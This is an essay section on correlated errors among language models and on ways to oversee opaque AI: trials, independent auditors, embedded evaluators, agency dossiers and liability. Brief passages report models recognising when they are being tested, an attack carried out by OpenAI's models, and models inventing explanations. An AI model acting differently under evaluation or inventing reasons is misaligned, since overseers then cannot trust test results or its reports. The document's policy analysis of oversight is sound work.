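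Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges this similar would be worth only 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model managed 71.8 percent. However, Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 people, who were often divided themselves. Some of these shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

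*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

Voting among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2 percent). That was more than twice the number predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed.

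Using models from different suppliers prevents fewer shared errors than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether pairs of models accepted the same false statements, judging by the models' internal states, in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second way of reading the models, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

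By the formula for two screeners, if each model is wrong 20 percent of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers that chance to 4.2 percent. So an organization that wants a second model to check its first should usually care more about the second model's accuracy than about who made it.

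### Did regulation make them alike?

On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models' agreement on wrong answers rose by about 7 percentage points if they came from the same company and by about 8 if they shared a basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be partly because good models no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are on the same misleading questions.

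*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how companies reuse the same base models, training data and tokenizers (programs that split text into pieces). *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that different algorithms can reach the same decisions about people even when they share only some components. It suggests that developers who have no good reason to prefer one option should choose arbitrarily rather than follow convention.

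AI can spread conventions. Programmers often pick a "seed", a number that starts a random-number generator. Almost any number will do, but many people choose 42 as a joke. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that seed 42 became much more common as programmers adopted coding assistants. The assistants made code more uniform in style, but overall approaches stayed diverse because people still chose those themselves.

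This convergence happened without a regulator, as it did in corn, where seed companies adopted Texas cytoplasm to save money. The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so they can't explain the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured in 2025.

Rules could still add to the problem. The EU's harmonised standards offer the easiest way to show compliance, so companies have a reason to copy the approved method even if another would work as well. Bank risk rules can have a similar effect, since a formula that treats an asset as safe gives every bank the same reason to buy it. According to *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a paper on trading algorithms, the international Financial Stability Board has warned that overly prescriptive rules, even ones meant to increase diversity, could make firms' algorithms more alike by narrowing what is allowed.

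That concern is plausible, but none of the studies of shared errors tested the effect of a legal standard. Because of the EU's delay, researchers could test it by recording how companies build their hiring and lending systems now and checking after 2027 whether the designs have converged more than those of similar companies elsewhere.

Market rules may also determine whether AI systems keep making similar choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models' choices agreed very strongly on the first day. Whether that agreement lasted depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded to those choices.

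### Standards for reports and standards for designs

Interface standards cover what passes between a system and the outside world, so they can make very different systems comparable. For example, one might require every log to record the time, input, output and software version in the same format. Design standards, such as a rule that all credit models must be scorecards, cover how systems work inside, so they make the systems themselves more alike.

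An interface standard could have helped in 1970. If every bag of seed had carried a label stating its cytoplasm, officials who saw the first damaged fields in 1969 could have worked out how much of the next crop was at risk. The label wouldn't have made the corn more uniform, unlike a rule requiring seed companies to use the cheapest approved method.

A regulator can also set a standard for results. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of N95 respirators, which must filter out at least 95 percent of airborne particles. Manufacturers can use any material that does this. But a results standard can become a design standard if only one method can pass, or if every company trains its models on the same public test. A limit on opaque serial depth, discussed in the previous section, is already a design standard, but a loose one, because companies could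 build very different models within it.

Even an interface standard can lead to monoculture if everyone uses the same software to meet it. In 2014 researchers found a bug in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used for encrypted connections. The bug, named Heartbleed, let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a site's memory. Sites that followed the same encryption standard with different software were unaffected. So a regulator that publishes a format for AI logs should be wary of also supplying the only program that writes them.

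### Switching suppliers and spreading fixes

Common interfaces also make systems more resilient, because they let people switch suppliers. Chen reached all 67 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and the reported experiments cost only about $270. A hospital with a similar arrangement could replace its model within hours of an outage or a sudden price rise. The new model might still make many of the same mistakes, and the hospital would depend on the service that connects it to the models.

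The supplier of a shared system can repair it for all its users at once, but a bad update can break it for all of them just as quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. Suppliers can reduce this danger by sending an update to a small share of users first.

The corn industry came to rely on quick replacement as well as variety. The National Research Council reports that the six most popular breeding lines' share of the land planted with hybrids fell from 71 percent in 1969 to 43 percent in 1980. Breeders also watched for new diseases and kept many advanced lines in reserve, and most doubted that their crop was seriously vulnerable. An organization that depends on one AI model could similarly keep a different one ready and practise switching to it.

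Measuring how much models' errors overlap could help show in advance where the risk is greatest, and Kim and colleagues point out that anyone can do this with existing test results. Audits under laws such as New York City's assess each hiring tool separately, so they would miss a group of applicants whom every tool rejects.

Farming shows that such measurements can work and that people may ignore them. In the 1970s a researcher named Adams compared American bean varieties on 36 traits, considered how widely farmers grew each one, and concluded that pinto beans faced the highest risk of an epidemic. Within five growing seasons a fungus called rust struck the pinto fields of Colorado and Wyoming, the two states at greatest risk, and did $15 million to $20 million of damage in 1982 alone. Most pinto farmers kept planting susceptible varieties until the epidemic arrived. They were probably in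 a similar position to the two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, since a farmer who switched alone would have given up a bean that sold well and done little to protect the region.

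## Can a system be overseen without being simplified?

A standard that covers only a system's results or reporting lets engineers design the system as they like, but someone still has to check that it is safe. Governments can test what it does, send in outside experts, give courts and officials better tools for understanding it, or make its owner pay for the harm it causes. None of these methods requires a simpler design, though each can miss serious problems.

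### Approving drugs without knowing how they work

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, usually through randomized trials. Researchers randomly choose which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or the usual treatment. The two groups should then be alike on average in every other respect, so if one does much better, the drug is probably the reason, even if nobody knows how it works.

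The FDA doesn't require a company to know how its drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* cites metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose workings are still unclear. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023, or about 8 percent. The European Medicines Agency's figure was 12 of 424, or about 3 percent. So researchers usually have some idea of how a new drug works, but regulators will approve a drug without that knowledge.

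In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued for treating medical AI the same way. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the physics well, but doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much of the breast as possible on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one will miss more of its patients' tumours.

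London also interprets the pneumonia example differently. The model correctly predicted that asthma patients had a low risk of dying under the usual care, which included intensive care. It would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed intensive care, which nobody had tested it for. He would therefore approve an AI tool for specific tasks, as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions, after trials comparing it with current practice. He would also require regular checks after approval.

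This is a good rule, but researchers found the asthma problem by reading a model. A trial that used the model to send patients home might have revealed it only after some had died.

*“Just” accuracy?* argues against London that when AI helps decide who gets scarce treatment, fairness requires an explanation as well as accuracy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* concludes that opaque systems shouldn't make such decisions alone, but that the arguments for requiring explanations aren't convincing when a person stays involved. Having a person involved is less reassuring than it sounds, given Green's evidence that people are often poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes.

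### What trials miss in AI

A ten-year-old drug trial still applies because the drug's molecule hasn't changed, but AI models change so quickly that a model might be out of use by the time a regulator had results from a two-year trial. Davies and Bearman first circulated their audit of monitorability disclosures in July 2026 and had updated it by October, largely because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

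Automated tests partly solve this, because a developer can rerun thousands of them on each new version within hours. They work well when a computer can check the answer immediately, but they can't show whether using the system helps patients live longer.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model's failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 3,000 tests without a failure let a regulator rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. But if people give the model ten million tasks a day, a failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly 10,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure.

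Drug trials have similar limits. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, five years after the FDA approved it, because a longer trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Unlike a drug, a model may recognize that it is being tested. The calculation above assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for models that often mention being evaluated. Apollo Research (2026) argues that tests must be hard to game, and that without deeper access outsiders may soon be unable to verify claims about whether people can keep control of a model.

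An approval system also needs a published standard. According to ARI (2026), the advocacy group that criticized California's SB 53 as inadequate, the Trump administration is regularly blocking the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. Unlike a drug company, which knows what evidence the FDA wants before it starts a trial, an AI company in this position doesn't know what to test. The public also can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous.

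### Sending in outside experts

A tester who can use only the public version of a chatbot may misjudge what it can do. A chatbot that won't explain how to grow a dangerous virus may not know how, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. A tester with access to a version without that training can find out which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

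Several legislatures have turned to independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with some form of government approval that assess AI systems. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California's SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 and that the state is supposed to certify verifiers by 2028. The California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary and says verifiers must be independent of the companies they assess. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill covers audits of whether a system complies with state law, as well as assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

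From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the state's law and their internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must have access to all the materials it needs (DLA Piper, 2026). But the audit checks compliance, so a company that faithfully follows a weak safety plan could pass.

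The Illinois developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Under a draft federal law, the government would license verifiers, but developers would still hire them. An auditor may therefore worry about losing next year's contract if its report is harsh. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. Tech Policy Press points to Enron, the American energy company whose collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting.

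An evaluator can also depend on a company for computing power. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Stan reports that OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, paid for them. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but few evaluators could afford such an investigation without the company's help.

Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common assessment fund instead. Illinois already lets a state agency divide the cost of administering its law among large developers, and legislators could extend that to auditors' fees.

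An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this would help. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. But AI risks are harder to measure than pollution, so a second auditor couldn't always prove the first one wrong.

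A common fund also needs a body to run it, and the industry could try to capture that body. FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers, requires its board to have more public members than industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that public members' own conflicts of interest can still gradually change the board's priorities. A bill in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have made verifiers disclose their funding and check that their boards were independent of the AI industry, but the law the Assembly passed only ordered a study.

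Even annual audits may come too late. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that companies may make the most important decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. He proposes placing a few outsiders permanently inside each AI company, where they could read internal messages and logs and ask to question executives. Davies and Bearman also suggest embedded evaluators, because most published figures on monitorability come from companies' private tests.

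But experts who work inside a company for years may start to see things its way. American supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. Rotating embedded experts would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would have to learn from scratch how the company really works.

### When government itself is hard to follow

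Experts' findings still have to make sense to judges, legislators and citizens. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that American law has struggled with this since 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads. A government needs experts to deal with a complicated industry, but the more expert it becomes, the harder it is for anyone else to tell whether it is acting well. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". He reverses Scott's idea, using "scrutability" for how well outsiders can understand the government.

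The Supreme Court at first limited the commission so severely that by the late 1890s it did little more than collect data. After Congress gave it explicit power to set rates in 1906, judges largely stopped asking whether a freight rate was right and instead asked whether the commission had followed fair procedures and had enough evidence. Later agencies dealt with harder science, which made judges even more dependent on them. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," while discussing a 1984 case about air pollution.

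Each new procedure made individual decisions easier to review, but together they made government slower and harder to follow. Caputo calls this burden the "scrutability tax". His example is the limit on fine particles in the air, which the Environmental Protection Agency revised in 2024. Changing that one number took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction, although the law requires only a "concise general statement". At two minutes per comment, one official would have needed almost 12 years of full-time work to read them all.

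The example doesn't show how much of that time was wasted. Some comments may have improved the rule, and companies that stood to lose from it would have had reason to delay it under any procedure. Caputo also acknowledges that he emphasizes technology over politics in his history. But he makes a good case that complicated procedures favour those who can afford lawyers. For example, a construction company that threatens to sue over a pollution rule gets more attention than the children with asthma who will breathe the air.

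Recent Supreme Court decisions have moved power from agencies to judges, Congress and the president. Caputo thinks this makes government easier to follow but less capable, much as replanting made forests easier to manage but less resilient. He would use AI to explain government's complexity rather than reduce it. A chatbot could explain a proposed rule to citizens, with links to the evidence. Other tools could group comments by the objection they raise, or show legislators how a cost estimate changes under different assumptions.

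### A dossier, a trigger and a new kind of deference

Federal agencies also use AI for their own work. They had reported more than 3,600 uses by spring 2026, and Caputo proposes three legal changes to keep the agencies accountable for them.

He would first require a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover what the system does, whether a person reviews its output, what data it uses, how well it works for different groups, how it failed in stress tests, how the agency monitors it and who is responsible for it. It would also include a log of changes and any limits a vendor has placed on inspection. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more documentation than one that sorts mail, but neither would have to be interpretable. People could challenge a decision in court by pointing to gaps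 in the dossier.

The second proposal covers updates. Suppose an update lowers a system's approval rate for disability claims from 40 percent to 34 percent. With 100,000 claims a year, the system would refuse benefits to 6,000 more people annually, although the written rule is the same. Caputo would treat this as a material change, so the agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. A change in the factors a system relies on, its treatment of different groups or its basic architecture could also count. If an update effectively changed the legal standard, the agency would have to go through the full process for amending a rule.

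If a threshold for such changes applied to each update separately, the agency could easily get around it, for example by making six updates that each lower approvals by one point. It should therefore compare each new version with the last one it announced.

Finally, Caputo wants courts to practise "deference to audit". A judge would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system properly and an independent body had verified this. Someone challenging the decision could still win by proving a specific fault, such as a bias that the tests missed. Agencies would have their own audit units, with outside checks by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A central office would review the systems with the greatest impact.

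This presumption would be only as reliable as the audits behind it. German supervisors approved banks' risk models after rigorous checks, and the models still underestimated defaults. A judge who learned only that a dossier was complete would know little about whether the system refused the right claims, so auditors would need to reinvestigate a sample of the claims.

Caputo says his plan will fail unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If the two grow at the same rate, he says, the dossier becomes just another layer of procedure. METR's inquiry cost $400,000, which isn't encouraging, but one investigation of an unusual attack is a poor guide to the cost of routine audits.

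### What if the translator is wrong?

A judge who relies on AI to read a 10,000-page record can't easily tell when the AI has left something out. Caputo recognizes that language models can invent reasons, and that an agency could design its chatbot to favour its own proposals. He would require explanations to cite the record and test whether the factors they mention affect the system's decisions in similar cases. These checks catch false statements better than omissions, because a summary could cite ten real documents and still leave out the one study that contradicts the agency.

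Similar models may also miss the same mistakes. Suppose an agency's model makes 100 errors in a record and the court uses a second model to check it. If the second model misses one error in ten, 10 remain. If it resembles the first model and misses half, 50 remain, and the judge has more confidence in them because the record has been checked.

A translator also cannot report reasons that nobody recorded. If an opaque network refused a disability claim, the translator could summarize the file accurately, but the summary might have nothing to do with why the network refused it.

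Letting each side examine the full record with its own tools would be safer. An agency, a company and a patients' group would each have reason to look for what the others' summaries left out. Court staff could also test each tool on records with planted errors. Everyone would still need access to the original documents for when the tools fail. Caputo would make chatbot explanations of proposed rules non-binding, which protects the official text. But a citizen who trusts a wrong explanation may miss the chance to object.

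### Making the owner pay

Liability can in principle work without anyone inspecting the system. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a $5 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. The safeguard would reduce the expected damage from $10 million to $2 million. Since that $8 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, a company that has to pay for all the damage would have a reason to buy it, even if the government didn't know what the safeguard was.

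But a company worth only $300 million can't pay more than that. The $5 million safeguard would cut its expected loss from $3 million to $0.6 million, saving it only $2.4 million, so it skips the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would probably want to inspect the system before setting a price. Fortune (2026) predicts that a bill called the FRONTIER Act would create a market for outside verification that eventually attracts insurers.

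Some harms are too large for insurers as well. American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident at roughly $16 billion, and the government also inspects reactors. No payment could make up for a pandemic that killed millions of people.

Liability also fails when harm is spread thinly. If a pricing program overcharges a million people by $20 each, the total is $20 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $20 and many won't notice. People can combine their claims in a class action, as Robodebt's victims did, but someone has to discover the pattern first, and a job applicant may never learn that the same software rejected her everywhere.

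A victim who does sue has to prove that the system caused the harm. Where the law requires negligence, she must also show that the company didn't take reasonable care, which means examining how it built and tested the system. Liability therefore works better when another law makes companies keep logs.

Caputo describes a crash in August 1871, when a speeding train hit a stationary one at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 passengers. The railroad was liable for negligence, yet an investigation found that it "had broken no existing law". Compensation could help the victims' families, but it didn't set rules for preventing future crashes.

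Fines for breaking safety rules are a separate tool, and they can be small compared with the danger. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois's law addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is 0.3 percent of $1 billion.

### Cost, blind spots and timing

| Approach | Main cost | What it can miss | When it acts |
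|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome testing | Trials can take years, but automated tests are cheap to repeat | Rare failures, changes in later versions, different behaviour outside tests | Before release, if the law requires approval |
| Outside experts | Skilled staff, computing power and security | What the company hides, or what the experts have come to accept | During development if embedded, otherwise often once a year |
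| Better tools for overseers | Building and checking the tools, and keeping dossiers | Omissions, and errors that similar models share | When an agency acts or someone challenges it |
| Liability | Little at first, then lawsuits and compensation | Harm that is diffuse, hard to prove or too large to pay for | After the harm, though the threat can prevent some of it |

For ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong loan decision, a late remedy may be good enough, and incident reports can help prevent a repeat. If an AI system could help someone start a pandemic, it has to be checked before it can do harm. Testing alone is a weak defence if the model can recognize the test. Embedded experts would be most valuable in such cases, because they could also examine how the company trained the model and how it behaved in the company's everyday work.
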